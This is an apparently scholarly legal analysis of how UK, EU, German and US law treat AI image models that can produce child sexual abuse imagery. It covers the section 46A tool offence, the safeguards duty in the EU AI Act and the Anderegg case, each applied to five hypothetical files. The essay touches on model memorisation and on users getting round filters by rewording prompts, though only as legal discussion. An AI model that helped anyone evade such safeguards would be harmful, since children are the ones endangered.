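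The difference between copyright and criminal law can also help the prosecution when a model has memorised pictures. Copyright owners must show that the defendant took a substantial part of their work. If a model reproduces an abuse image in blurred or altered form, the result may be a poor copy of the original, but it may still be indecent and look like a photograph, which is all the criminal definition requires.

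But courts should be slower to stretch a criminal statute, because a person facing prison has a stronger claim to clear warning than a company facing damages. The *Getty* judge applied a 1988 law to cloud storage, relying on the principle that an Act is "always speaking", which allows courts to apply old words to new technology. She also quoted Lord Wilberforce's 1981 warning that judges should hesitate when the new thing is "different in kind or dimension", and that they may not fill gaps. A new image format is clearly the same kind of thing as an old one, but a learned function that can produce endless new pictures is arguably not.

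A more practical problem is whether the person who has the model knows what went into it. The judge said that, had it mattered, she would have found that Stability knew enough about how it made its model. Its staff had discussed watermarks in the training data, and the company had reason to know that the data included Getty's pictures. Someone who downloads the finished model usually knows none of this, much like the man in *Atkins* who did not know about his browser's cache. The judge found that British users had downloaded these models many times, perhaps millions.

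Copyright and child protection also have different aims. GEMA wants AI companies to pay for music, and laut.de reports that it already offers them a licence and a dataset of cleared works, but nobody can license an abuse photograph. The concern in *Osborne* about lasting records of a child's abuse applies fully to a memorised photograph that people can recover from a model, but hardly applies to a model that has memorised no such photographs, however capable it is.

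### The five files

On this view, File A, the encrypted archive, is still illegal to possess, but File B, the general-purpose model, is lawful. Its owner commits a content offence only by generating an illegal image with it.

File C, the model with illegal images in its training set, is also lawful unless it has memorised one of them. *Getty* supports treating training history as irrelevant to what the file contains, and Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument supports an exception for a picture that someone can recover. Extraction experiments are needed to estimate how often that happens. Even if a picture could be recovered, the *Atkins* problem would remain.

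The result for File D, the adapter made to produce abuse imagery, is the hardest to accept, because the Home Office would call it legal under the older offences even though somebody made it for an obviously criminal purpose. It may also be the most likely of the models to contain a picture. The technical primer in *Getty* says that training for too long on the same data, or on data with too little variety, can cause memorisation, and an adapter may have been trained on a small collection of similar images. A prosecutor relying on a content offence would still have to prove that this adapter, run with File B, can reproduce one of those images.

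File E, the general model after capability removal, has the same status as File B. If owning a model that can make illegal images was never possession of those images, removing the ability cannot change what the owner possesses. The removal would matter to a content offence only if the original model had memorised an illegal image.

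## The view that the offence should turn on what a model was made for

Parliament addressed File D, the adapter made to produce abuse imagery, by creating a tool offence. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Under section 46A, the prosecution has to show what the file was made for, and the court does not have to decide whether the file contains a picture.

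The offence may not be in force yet. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but most of it starts only on dates that ministers set by regulation, and the official text still marked section 72 as "prospective" on 25 August. Ministers issued a fourth set of commencement regulations in October, so anyone relying on the offence needs to check whether those or later regulations cover section 72. A person who trained a model before section 72 takes effect is not guilty of making it, because the offence is not retrospective, but he commits the possession offence if he keeps the model afterwards.

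### What section 46A prohibits

A person commits the offence by making or adapting a thing for use in creating child sexual abuse (CSA) images, or in facilitating their creation. A person also commits it by possessing, supplying or offering to supply a CSA image-generator, which means a thing made or adapted for that use. Someone can therefore be guilty of offering a model that nobody has bought, or of possessing one they have never run.

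"Thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form. Weights are plainly information in electronic form, so the argument in *Getty* about whether the law covers only physical articles does not arise. Including services matters because a seller can keep the weights on a server and charge people to use them. The seller is then still supplying a CSA image-generator, even though the customer may possess nothing.

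The word "facilitating" makes it easier to prosecute someone for an adapter, which cannot create an image without a larger model. It might also cover a collection of training pictures assembled for the purpose, or a written guide, although the Act deals with guides separately. According to the Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, the older ban on paedophile manuals left out advice on making pseudo-photographs, and Parliament has now added it.

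The offence covers tools for making indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children, and "prohibited images" such as cartoons and drawings. The maximum sentence is five years in prison for a tool made for any of these images. Possessing a prohibited image carries at most three years, so a person could face a longer sentence for a tool they never used than for possessing the kind of drawings it was made to produce.

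### The defences

The prosecution has to prove that the thing is a CSA image-generator and that the defendant possessed it. If judges follow *Okoro*, proving possession means proving that he had custody or control of the file and knew he had it. The defendant then has to prove any defence, normally on the balance of probabilities.

| Defence | Making or adapting | Possessing | Supplying or offering |
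|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sent it unasked, and the defendant did not keep it for an unreasonable time | No | Yes | No |
| The defendant did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was | No | Yes | Yes |
| The defendant acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The defendant acted for an intelligence agency or for Ofcom's online safety work | Yes | Yes | Yes |

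The second defence protects someone who downloads an adapter with a misleading name and no warning of what it does, but not the person who made it. Parliament may have thought makers did not need the defence, since it is hard to make something *for* a purpose without knowing the purpose.

Section 46A has no equivalent of the "legitimate reason" defence available for possessing an image. An academic or journalist who gets hold of one of these models would have to rely on the crime-prevention defence or on a separate scheme for authorised testing. Parliament also excluded a defence that trafficking victims can use for many other crimes. The minister Jess Phillips moved that amendment in the Commons committee (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate*, 2025).

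### Companies, Scotland and Northern Ireland

Companies can commit the offence, and it also covers UK companies and nationals who act abroad. If a company commits it with the "consent or connivance" of a director or manager, section 46C makes that person guilty too. A director who knew that staff were building such a tool and let them carry on could go to prison, but failing to notice would not be enough to make a director guilty under this section.

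Sections 73 and 74 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* create similar offences in Northern Ireland and Scotland, which the official text also marked as prospective in August. The Northern Irish version is nearly identical. The Scottish version leaves out prohibited images, so a model made only to produce drawings of abuse would fall outside it. It also has no equivalent of section 46C, although general Scots law on company officers may fill that gap.

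### Purpose, design or foreseeable use

Suppose a developer adapts a model to produce adult pornography and publishes the model. He has no interest in child sexual abuse (CSA) images but knows that some people will use the model to make them. Has he adapted the model "for use for" creating CSA images?

If the phrase refers to his purpose, he has not committed the offence. If it refers to the model's design, the answer depends on whether anything about the model makes it especially suited to producing abuse imagery. If foreseeable use is enough, he has committed the offence, and so, probably, has every developer of a capable image model who knows that people use such models to make this imagery.

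Ministers have consistently described an offence narrower than one based on foreseeable use. In April 2025 one told the Lords that the offence was for models "optimised to create child sexual abuse material" (Westminster Brief, *AI*). In November the government's speech referred to "fine-tuned models that facilitate the creation" of such material (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The Home Office goes furthest in its factsheet, promising that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers".

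Section 46A does not contain the word "optimised" or any exemption for developers. A company that built a model specifically to generate abuse imagery would be guilty even though it is a developer. The promise is accurate only for developers who make models for other purposes, and only if foreseeable use is not enough to make them guilty.

*Pepper v Hart* (1993) allows judges to use a minister's clear statement to Parliament to interpret an ambiguous Act. The two speeches in the Lords might qualify, although neither minister was addressing the adult-pornography example. The factsheet would not qualify because it came out on 11 May 2026, after Parliament had passed the Act, so no member could have relied on it when voting. The official text of section 72 has no explanatory notes, so a court would have to rely mainly on the section's wording.

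The phrase "made or adapted for use for" also appears in the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, which defines an offensive weapon as an article "made or adapted for use for causing injury to the person". In *R v Simpson* (1983), the Court of Appeal held that a flick knife is made for causing injury. An ordinary kitchen knife is not, even though its manufacturer knows that some people will use one to stab someone. If judges give the words the same meaning in section 46A, foreseeable use would not be enough. They would look at what kind of thing the model is, which is close to asking about its design.

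The 1953 Act also covers any article that the person carrying it intends to use to cause injury, so a kitchen knife is an offensive weapon if the person carrying it plans to stab someone with it. Section 46A has no such rule. A person who downloads a general-purpose model and plans to make abuse images with it does not possess a CSA image-generator. He commits a crime only when he adapts the model for that use, makes an image, or does enough to be guilty of an attempt.

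A late change to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* suggests that the maker's purpose also matters. An earlier draft for Northern Ireland, in the Bill's amendment papers, made it an offence "to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a CSA image-generator". In March 2026 the Home Office minister Lord Hanson proposed separating making from the rest. The new wording, in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026), makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for" creating the images. That reads more naturally as describing the maker's purpose. Hanson said that these amendments did not change the policy (Parallel Parliament, 2026), so a court should not read too much into them.

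Makers have no knowledge defence, which supports this interpretation. If foreseeable use were enough, a developer who had no reason to suspect what his model could do would have no such defence, while a website that supplied the same model would. Parliament probably did not mean to treat the developer more harshly than the website. If making requires a purpose, the developer has not committed the offence and does not need a defence.

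In a making case, a court will probably ask about the maker's purpose, and in a possession case, about what kind of thing the model is. The answers will usually agree, since a model's training data and its seller's description are evidence of both. They could differ for an adapter that somebody made to generate abuse imagery but that does not work. Section 46A does not expressly require a working tool. The maker had the purpose and would be guilty at least of an attempt, but it is less clear that a later owner possesses a CSA image-generator.

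The test is harder to apply to a model made for more than one purpose. The Budapest Convention's offence for hacking tools covers devices designed or adapted "primarily" for crime, but section 46A doesn't include that word. Someone who adapts a model to produce every kind of sexual image, including abuse imagery, may be guilty even if he expects most users to want the legal kind. The prosecution's case is much weaker if he merely doesn't care what users do with the model.

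### The offence for nudification tools

The same Act contains a second tool offence, with wording that deals with some of these questions directly. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserted section 66I into the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The offence concerns "purported intimate images", meaning fakes that appear to show a person in an intimate state. It is mainly aimed at nudification tools and came into force on 29 June 2026.

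Under section 66I, a person makes or supplies a thing for use as a generator of these images if "a reasonable person (having regard to all the circumstances)" would think so. A developer therefore can't avoid liability by claiming that he intended a different use. He has a defence if he proves that he took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool to create such images without consent. That defence would be of little use to someone who set out to make a tool for abusers, so it makes more sense if section 66I also covers developers whose products have legitimate uses.

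Unlike the offence covering fakes of adults, section 46A has no reasonable-person test or reasonable-steps defence. This is further evidence that it does not cover careless developers, because Parliament is unlikely to have given them a defence for fakes of adults and none for the more serious offence about children. A prosecutor could reply that Parliament wanted to be stricter about child abuse. But if carelessness were enough under section 46A, even a developer who had taken every reasonable precaution might be guilty, which is hard to reconcile with anything ministers said about the offence.

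| | Section 46A | Section 66I |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Child sexual abuse images | Fake intimate images of a person |
| Making, adapting, supplying or offering | Yes | Yes |
| Possession | Yes | No |
| Reasonable-person test | No | Yes |
| Defence of taking all reasonable steps | No | Yes |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |

Merely keeping a nudification tool on a laptop is not an offence under section 66I. England also has no general offence of possessing an adult's intimate image, though it punishes possession of indecent images of children. In both cases, Parliament has treated keeping the tool much as it treats keeping the image.

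On 15 October 2026 the Home Office published guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*. The guidance is non-statutory and concerns section 66I and its supporting sections, so it does not settle what section 46A means. Police may still find parts of it useful by analogy, because both offences use the words "makes or adapts a thing" and define "thing" in the same way.

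### The European Union's planned offence

The EU is considering a similar rule. In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, provisionally agreed to revise the 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. According to INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines, the revision covers AI systems "specifically designed or adapted" to produce child sexual abuse material (*AI-Generated CSAM*, 2026).

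The word "specifically" would make it difficult to argue that foreseeable misuse of a general-purpose model is enough for the offence. But the revised directive was still awaiting formal adoption on 2 December 2026. Once the EU adopts it, each member state will have to write it into national law, and small differences between national definitions could bring back the British ambiguity.

### The case for a test of purpose

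A tool offence allows police to act against people who trade in models but never make a picture themselves. In March 2025, Dan Sexton, the Internet Watch Foundation's chief technology officer, told MPs that analysts had found dozens of models trained on real victims of abuse, as the foundation reported in *AI giving offenders 'DIY child sexual abuse' tool*.

The offence also fits the argument in *Osborne* about reducing demand. If buying and keeping these models is a crime, fewer people may pay for them, which would give sellers less reason to train new ones on a victim's likeness.

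This rule poses little risk to people who use ordinary software. A graphic designer would not have to rely on prosecutors' discretion, as she would under the latent-ability reading, because nobody made her image model to produce abuse imagery. She can also tell roughly what the rule prohibits, which matters for an offence punishable by prison.

### General models that can do the same thing

The main objection is that a test of purpose ignores what a model can do. If a general-purpose model and a specialised one both produce convincing abuse images, the danger to children may be similar, yet the general-purpose model is lawful to make, share and keep. Offenders may also need specialised models less as general-purpose ones improve, and the offence would then cover less of the problem. The Internet Watch Foundation's evidence shows that specialised models exist and that people trade them, but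 not what share of abuse imagery comes from them.

Members of the House of Lords raised this problem during the debates on the Bill. In November 2025, one member pointed to reports that offenders were using Stable Diffusion, and to the abuse material in its training data. According to the Parallel Parliament transcript, the member presented a further amendment as one that would add to the tool offence rather than replace it.

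Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, proposed a new section 46D in March 2026. According to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* amendment papers, it would have required providers of online services, including generative AI models, to assess the risk of people using their services to create these images. A provider under Ofcom's supervision that found a risk would have had to report it within two working days and then agree on steps to reduce it. A supporter argued that developers should not release "highly capable models to the public" without first checking whether they can create such images, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The enacted law does not include section 46D.

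Supporters of a purpose test can answer that the objection is about what providers should do before releasing a model, and that a prison sentence for possession is a poor way to make them do it. It would fall on millions of users who had no say in how the model was built. If Parliament wants developers to check their models, it can impose that duty on them directly and leave section 46A for people who make or keep tools for abuse. Supporters can also point out that someone who uses a general-purpose model to make an abuse image already faces up to ten years in prison, but this is a weaker answer because it helps only after the image exists and the police have found it.

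Even with such a duty, a model's purpose is easy to disguise. A seller can give an adapter an innocent name and say nothing about what it is for. How well the offence works will depend on how well investigators can prove what a model was made for, and a possession case may depend on the intentions of a stranger who trained the model years earlier in another country.

### The five files

File A, the encrypted archive, is not a CSA image-generator if somebody made it only to store pictures. Its owner is already guilty of possessing the pictures, so the new offence would add nothing.

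File B, the general-purpose model, is lawful unless a court decides that foreseeable use is enough for the offence. This is true even if its owner plans to misuse it, because section 46A has no equivalent of the rule that a kitchen knife becomes an offensive weapon when the person carrying it intends to injure someone with it.

The status of File C depends on how the illegal images got into its training set. If the developer collected billions of pictures from the internet and some happened to be illegal, the model was not made to produce abuse imagery. If the developer included them so that the model could produce more, C was made for that purpose and is a CSA image-generator, even if it behaves exactly like B. An owner who did not know this, and had no cause to suspect it, would have a defence.

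Parliament wrote the offence for files like File D. The adapter's maker had the prohibited purpose, and the adapter at least facilitates creating the images, so the offence covers it even on a laptop without File B. The prosecution would not need to recover a training picture or generate a new one. The owner in this example knows that the file is on his machine, so his best defence would be to prove that he had no reason to suspect what it was for.

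File E is lawful for the same reason as File B. Its original developer made it for general use, and whoever altered it later was trying to stop it from producing abuse imagery. Even if the alteration worked badly and the model can still produce such imagery, it was not made for that purpose.

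## The view that the provider's safeguards should decide

Baroness Kidron wanted British law to make AI companies check whether people could use their services to create child sexual abuse images. Since 2 December 2026, a stricter EU rule has banned anyone from putting an AI system on the market there if users can readily make child sexual abuse material with it and its provider has not taken adequate steps to stop them. This safeguards duty covers general-purpose systems not built for abuse.

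The rule comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The regulation adds two items to Article 5, the Act's list of banned practices. One concerns realistic intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented, and the other, Article 5(1)(bb), concerns CSAM, including wholly synthetic material.

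### Two routes to a ban

Article 5(1)(bb) prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates CSAM. On its own, that could ban almost every capable image generator. Article 5(1a) therefore applies the ban to providers (the people or companies that develop a system and offer it under their own name) in only two situations.

The first is that producing such material is the system's intended purpose. The AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider has in mind, as specified in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider who sells a system for making abuse images cannot make it lawful by adding filters. The only exception is for conduct that national law permits. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) describes this conduct as having a medical, scientific or similar purpose. It can include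 authorised safety testing.

The second route does not depend on purpose. A regulator has to establish three things:

- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features make CSAM a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- Users can get that outcome without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

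The second route also helps with sellers who disguise a product's purpose, a problem the UK's section 46A handles poorly. An EU regulator could ignore the stated purpose and show that the system readily produces abuse images and has no safeguards to prevent it.

### What counts as adequate

The EU's legislators explained the standard in recital 12, one of the numbered paragraphs that introduce the regulation. Recitals are not legally binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

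The European Union gives examples of safeguards for each stage of developing and running a system. Before training, a developer can clean the data. During training, it can teach the model to refuse certain requests. Once the system is in use, the provider can filter prompts, check outputs before users see them, monitor for abuse and respond to reports. The listed measures are optional, so a provider that skips one may still comply if the others work well enough.

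Safeguards have to be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output. "Demonstrably" suggests that a provider needs evidence, such as test results, and cannot simply point to a filter. The provider must also account for foreseeable attempts to get around its safeguards.

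Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while recital 12 accepts safeguards that make it sufficiently less likely. No known filter stops everything, so a literal reading of the article might ban every capable image generator. A court would probably use the recital to avoid that result, but the recital would not protect a provider whose safeguards often fail.

The duty continues after launch. When users find a way around the safeguards, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures. What is reasonable depends partly on how the provider distributes the system, including through open-source releases.

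Recital 12 also states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. A company may build a powerful image model and keep it in its laboratory. The capability becomes a legal problem only when the company offers a system that has it but lacks adequate protection.

### Why possession falls outside the rule

Article 5(1)(bb) prohibits three activities, and possession is not one of them. Someone who downloads weights and leaves them on a disk has not marketed a system, put one into service or used one. The weights may not even be a "system", because the AI Act's original recitals describe a model as a component that needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become a system.

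The ban on use is also narrow. It applies only when a deployer (a person or organisation using a system under its own authority) uses the system for the purpose of making CSAM. A design studio that makes furniture adverts with a badly protected image generator does not break this rule, even if the generator's provider did. Accidental output is not a breach either.

The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional activities. INHOPE describes the new rules as prohibiting the intentional use of AI to make this material, but someone who does so for personal use appears to fall outside them, and that conduct is left to national criminal law.

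### Fines and guidance

The maximum fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized businesses, it is whichever is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €1 million would face a fine of at most €70,000.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rule against companies that developed both a system and the general-purpose model behind it, with some exceptions. It also enforces the rule for AI built into the largest online platforms. National authorities handle most other cases. The Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and order a company to correct a breach. If the company ignores the order, the Office can impose daily penalties. A fine does not rule out a criminal prosecution, although member states must respect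 the ban on punishing someone twice for the same offence.

Providers do not yet have final guidance on what this ban requires. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The Commission published general guidelines on Article 5 in February 2025, but they predate this ban and do not bind the courts.

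### When a provider is guilty of a user's crime

Safeguards can also matter in an ordinary criminal case. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, January 2026) examines when someone would be responsible under German law for CSAM that a stranger made with their model. It was published before the EU adopted its ban.

Computer scientists on the team wrote a baseline scenario and listed 11 properties of a model or service they could vary. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's central cybercrime office and two legal scholars then analysed the scenarios separately. The team compared their answers and settled disagreements in joint meetings.

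In the baseline scenario, a developer publishes a general-purpose image model for download. The developer used state-of-the-art safeguards during training but has no control over the model after release, and the terms of use do not mention CSAM. A user in Germany downloads the model and deliberately makes realistic abuse images with it.

Under German criminal law, the user is the main offender. The developer could be guilty of aiding and abetting, but only with intent, so carelessness is not enough. Conditional intent is sufficient, which roughly means recognising that a crime may happen and accepting it. The law does not apply to companies as such, so the defendant would be an individual, such as a researcher or a company's legal representative.

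| What changes | Effect on the provider's position |
|---|---|
| Type of model | If a third party modified the model, liability falls mainly on whoever modified it last |
| Purpose | Usually makes no difference, but advertising nudity helps to prove intent, and a stated purpose of making CSAM makes intent clear |
| Terms of use | A ban on CSAM gives no protection and may show that the provider foresaw the risk |
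| Moderation | State-of-the-art safeguards make liability unlikely, while weak or missing ones may show that the provider accepted the risk |
| Hosting | Running the model as a service may give the provider more knowledge of misuse and more power to stop it |
| Storing, sharing or selling outputs | Can lead to further offences if the provider knows that the outputs include CSAM |

In this analysis, a provider's liability for aiding and abetting depends mainly on its moderation. A charge is unlikely if the safeguards reduce the risk to a level criminal law tolerates. They must be state of the art when the user gets access, so at the time of download for a downloadable model and at every request for a hosted one. A developer who published a well-protected model in 2024 and left it online could therefore be in a weaker legal position by 2026.

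The finding on terms of use is less convincing. If a written ban on CSAM is evidence against the provider, a cautious lawyer might advise leaving it out, which would help nobody. Most developers of image models already know that people misuse them, so the ban does little to prove that the provider foresaw misuse. The ban is also some evidence that the provider did not accept the misuse, at least if the provider enforces the ban.

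A provider could also argue that German courts are reluctant to convict people of aiding a crime through ordinary business activity when they only thought a customer might break the law. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that other experts might disagree with their analysis, and they knew of no pending German prosecution of a generative AI provider.

Their concern does have a precedent. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of the internet provider CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers had used the service to reach CSAM. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

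The new EU rule may make such cases easier to bring. The study treats whether a provider complied with the AI Act as possible evidence of intent, and a provider that knowingly ignored Article 5 would struggle to deny that it had accepted the risk. Although the Act itself imposes fines, a breach could therefore contribute to a prison sentence.

### The UK's power to regulate AI services

The UK has taken the power to impose a similar duty but has not yet created one. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act. The new section allows ministers to amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from people using AI services to commit certain serious offences.

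Ministers could require AI services to assess and reduce these risks and to report child abuse content, and Ofcom would enforce those requirements. They could also exempt some kinds of service or include services based abroad. The power covers any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is only a small part of the service, but not a model running offline on someone's laptop.

The power would fill a gap in the Online Safety Act. According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), the Act already covers chatbots that work as search engines, produce pornography or let users share content with each other. It generally does not cover other pictures that a chatbot creates without searching the internet.

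According to Parallel Parliament, the minister Sarah Jones told the Commons in April 2026 that chatbots such as Grok "will have to proactively remove" illegal content or face action by Ofcom. This requirement will apply only once ministers make the regulations. They must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have put a draft before Parliament by then.

The provisions on AI-generated content in Part 17 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 consist of a power to make regulations and a duty to report on progress. They do not include an offence of making or supplying an AI chatbot that produces certain prohibited content. Two law firms, Clyde & Co in *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* and Wiggin in an article, nevertheless report that the Act creates this new offence.

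The firms were probably describing an earlier version of the Bill. The Lords voted for chatbot offences on 18 March 2026, and RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) predicted that the government would resist them in the Commons because it preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. Stephenson Harwood's account of the enacted law mentions the new power but no chatbot offence. The offences therefore probably did not survive, although a company would have to check the other Parts of the Act to be certain.

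The proposed offences were much broader than the EU rule. According to Parallel Parliament, one amendment, on terrorism and national security, would have made it a crime to supply a chatbot "which produces content" of the listed kinds. Its main offence did not expressly require any particular purpose or inadequate safeguards. Read literally, it could have made a careful developer criminally liable for a single answer containing such content.

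### The case for a safeguards duty

A safeguards duty can cover a capable general-purpose model without making it contraband. A test of purpose does not cover such a model, and the latent-ability reading would make it illegal to possess. Under the EU rule, the graphic designer can keep her image generator, and the company that supplied it has to make it reasonably safe.

It is also fairer to put the burden on the provider than on the user. The provider knows more about how it trained the system, can test it before release and can often update it afterwards. A user usually can't do much about a weak filter, and may not know that it is weak.

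The duty also applies before anyone has made an illegal picture. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the amendments, told Euronews (2026) that people had seen "a lacuna in the law" on deepfakes and that the amendments were a chance to address it.

Flexible wording is easier to defend in a rule about products than in a possession offence. Words like "reasonable" and "adequate" let the standard rise as safeguards improve. They would be a poor basis for imprisoning someone over a file on a laptop, but a company with lawyers and engineers can cope with more uncertainty, especially if it can consult the regulator before facing a fine.

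### The objections

Even a well-advised company may not know when it has done enough. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for "reproducible", and whether a picture qualifies depends largely on whose attempts count. Suppose a system's safeguards fail once in every 10,000 attempts, and each attempt is independent. A person who tries ten times has about a 0.1 per cent chance of getting a prohibited picture. If users make 10,000 attempts between them, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63 per cent. A million attempts would produce 100 failures on average.

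Any one user could hardly reproduce that output, but the service as a whole is almost certain to produce it. It is probably sensible to ask whether a determined user could get such pictures repeatedly, and to treat the total number of failures as evidence about the safeguards. The Commission's final guidelines would be a good place to settle this.

Small developers have a further problem, because large companies tend to set the state of the art. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues warn that German criminal law might unintentionally apply to researchers who share models, and that start-ups that merely reuse or fine-tune a model might have to pay for extensive moderation. The EU rule raises the same concern, because Recital 12 requires measures that are reasonable for "the specific AI system" but leaves unclear how far a regulator should consider the developer's budget.

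The lower cap on fines helps small firms, but an order to withdraw their only product could still ruin them. The 2026 regulation extended the lower cap to companies just above that size for many breaches of the AI Act, but not for breaches of Article 5.

The people doing the most harm may be the least likely to comply. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that the sites depicted 50 of them in deepfake pornography or associated them with it. They argue that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, while the EU's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms. They want the ban to cover misuse of open-weight models and sites that direct people to deepfake tools, and they want payment companies and web hosts to have duties too.

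Their evidence concerns sexual deepfakes of politicians, and they published it before the ban took effect, so it does not measure how well the ban works against CSAM. But a fine is unlikely to worry an anonymous seller on a dark-web forum. A safeguards duty suits companies that want to stay in business, so it does not replace a tool offence.

### The five files

The EU rule applies only if someone offers one of the five files on the laptop to others as part of an AI system, or uses one professionally to make CSAM. The rule does not make it illegal to keep the files.

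| File | Offering it in the EU as part of an AI system |
|---|---|
| A: encrypted archive | Rule does not apply, because an archive is not an AI system |
| B: general-purpose model | Lawful with adequate safeguards |
| C: model with illegal images in its training set | Lawful with adequate safeguards, but its training counts against the provider |
| D: adapter made for abuse imagery | Prohibited |
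| E: model B after capability removal | Lawful if the removal and any other safeguards are adequate |

File C may be in a worse position than File B even if the two behave alike. Article 5(1a) lists training among the things that can make illegal output foreseeable, and recital 12 includes data cleaning among the safeguards. A provider that never checked its training data would have to show that its other measures made up for it.

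The first route would cover a seller who combined File D with File B and offered the result for making abuse images, whatever filters he added. But the AI Act's definition of placing a product on the market requires commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gave the adapter away might fall outside the rule. An owner who only keeps the adapter certainly falls outside it, so his case would have to be dealt with under national offences such as section 46A.

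File E treats capability removal as itself a safeguard. It may be adequate if restoring the ability would take significant technical modification, but not if an ordinary user can still get prohibited pictures by rewording the prompt.

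## The view that possession at home is protected when no real child is depicted

In August 2026 a US federal appeals court held that the government could not prosecute a man for keeping obscene AI-generated images of children at home, because the children did not exist. American legislators who want an offence like the UK's section 46A would have to account for that ruling. If people may keep such images at home, it isn't obvious that a state can punish them for keeping a model that might produce them.

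### Obscenity and real children

American law has two separate grounds for banning sexual images of children. One is that the image is obscene, and the other is that making it harmed a real child. *Miller v. California* (1973) defines a work as obscene if, judged as a whole, it appeals to an unhealthy interest in sex by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

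The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, but *Stanley v. Georgia* protects people who keep obscene material at home. Later decisions kept this right narrow, so the government can still punish people for selling obscene material, and for importing it or carrying it across state lines even for private use.

*New York v. Ferber* (1982) held that states may ban sexual images of real children whether or not the images are obscene, because making them involves abuse and circulating them adds to the harm. *Osborne* extended this to images kept at home.

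In 1996 Congress also banned images that merely appear to show a minor, but the Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The government argued that abusers could use such images to groom children. The Court replied that the government could not ban speech fit for adults because children might see it. The government also argued that the images encourage abuse, but the Court found only a remote connection. The Court thought it implausible that virtual images support the market for real ones, since few people would risk prosecution for abusing children if computer images would do. Finally, the government argued that prosecutors would struggle to tell real images from virtual ones, and the Court answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

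Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003. Section 1466A, which the Act added to the federal criminal code, bans obscene images of minors and expressly does not require "that the minor depicted actually exist". The Act also rewrote the definition of child pornography to cover computer images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor. Pfefferkorn sees little difference between the new definition and the wording the Court had struck down, and in early 2024 she knew of no ruling on whether the new definition was constitutional.

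Section 1466A has a firmer legal basis, but prosecutors had rarely used it. In December 2023 Pfefferkorn found 138 decisions citing it, compared with 7,475 citing the main child pornography statute. Prosecutors must show that an image meets the *Miller* test, and not every image does. In 2022 an appeals court reversed a conviction over a simple drawing of a girl. Pfefferkorn also worries that community standards let jurors treat same-sex content more harshly.

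### Fictional and identifiable children

A sexual image made by altering an innocent picture of an identifiable child still involves a real child, and it harms her even though nobody abused her to make it. Most appeals courts that have considered such "morphed" images have held that the First Amendment does not protect them. The Eighth Circuit gives them some protection, but it still upheld a conviction for distributing one.

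The main federal statute appears to punish simple possession of a morphed image, although Pfefferkorn writes that it does not. The definition that applies to possession includes these images, and the defendant in *United States v. Mecham* (2020), which she cites, was convicted of possessing them.

Pfefferkorn thinks the First Amendment protects only the small category of images that are not obscene, do not depict an identifiable child, and do not come from a model trained on abuse photographs. The images in *Anderegg* were allegedly obscene and depicted no identifiable child. On appeal, the government did not raise whether the model had been trained on abuse photographs.

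### United States v. Anderegg

In October 2023 Instagram's parent company, Meta, reported that a user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated abuse images. Investigators linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, as summarised by Lee (2026), the government alleges that he used Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make hundreds of sexual images of children, though the Justice Department had announced thousands. The government concedes that none of the images in the charges depicts an actual child or can be linked to one.

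Anderegg faced charges of producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and of transferring obscene material to a child under 16. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Anderegg*, he asked the district court to dismiss the production and possession charges, arguing that he had a right to make and keep obscene material privately at home. In February 2025 Chief Judge James Peterson dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed.

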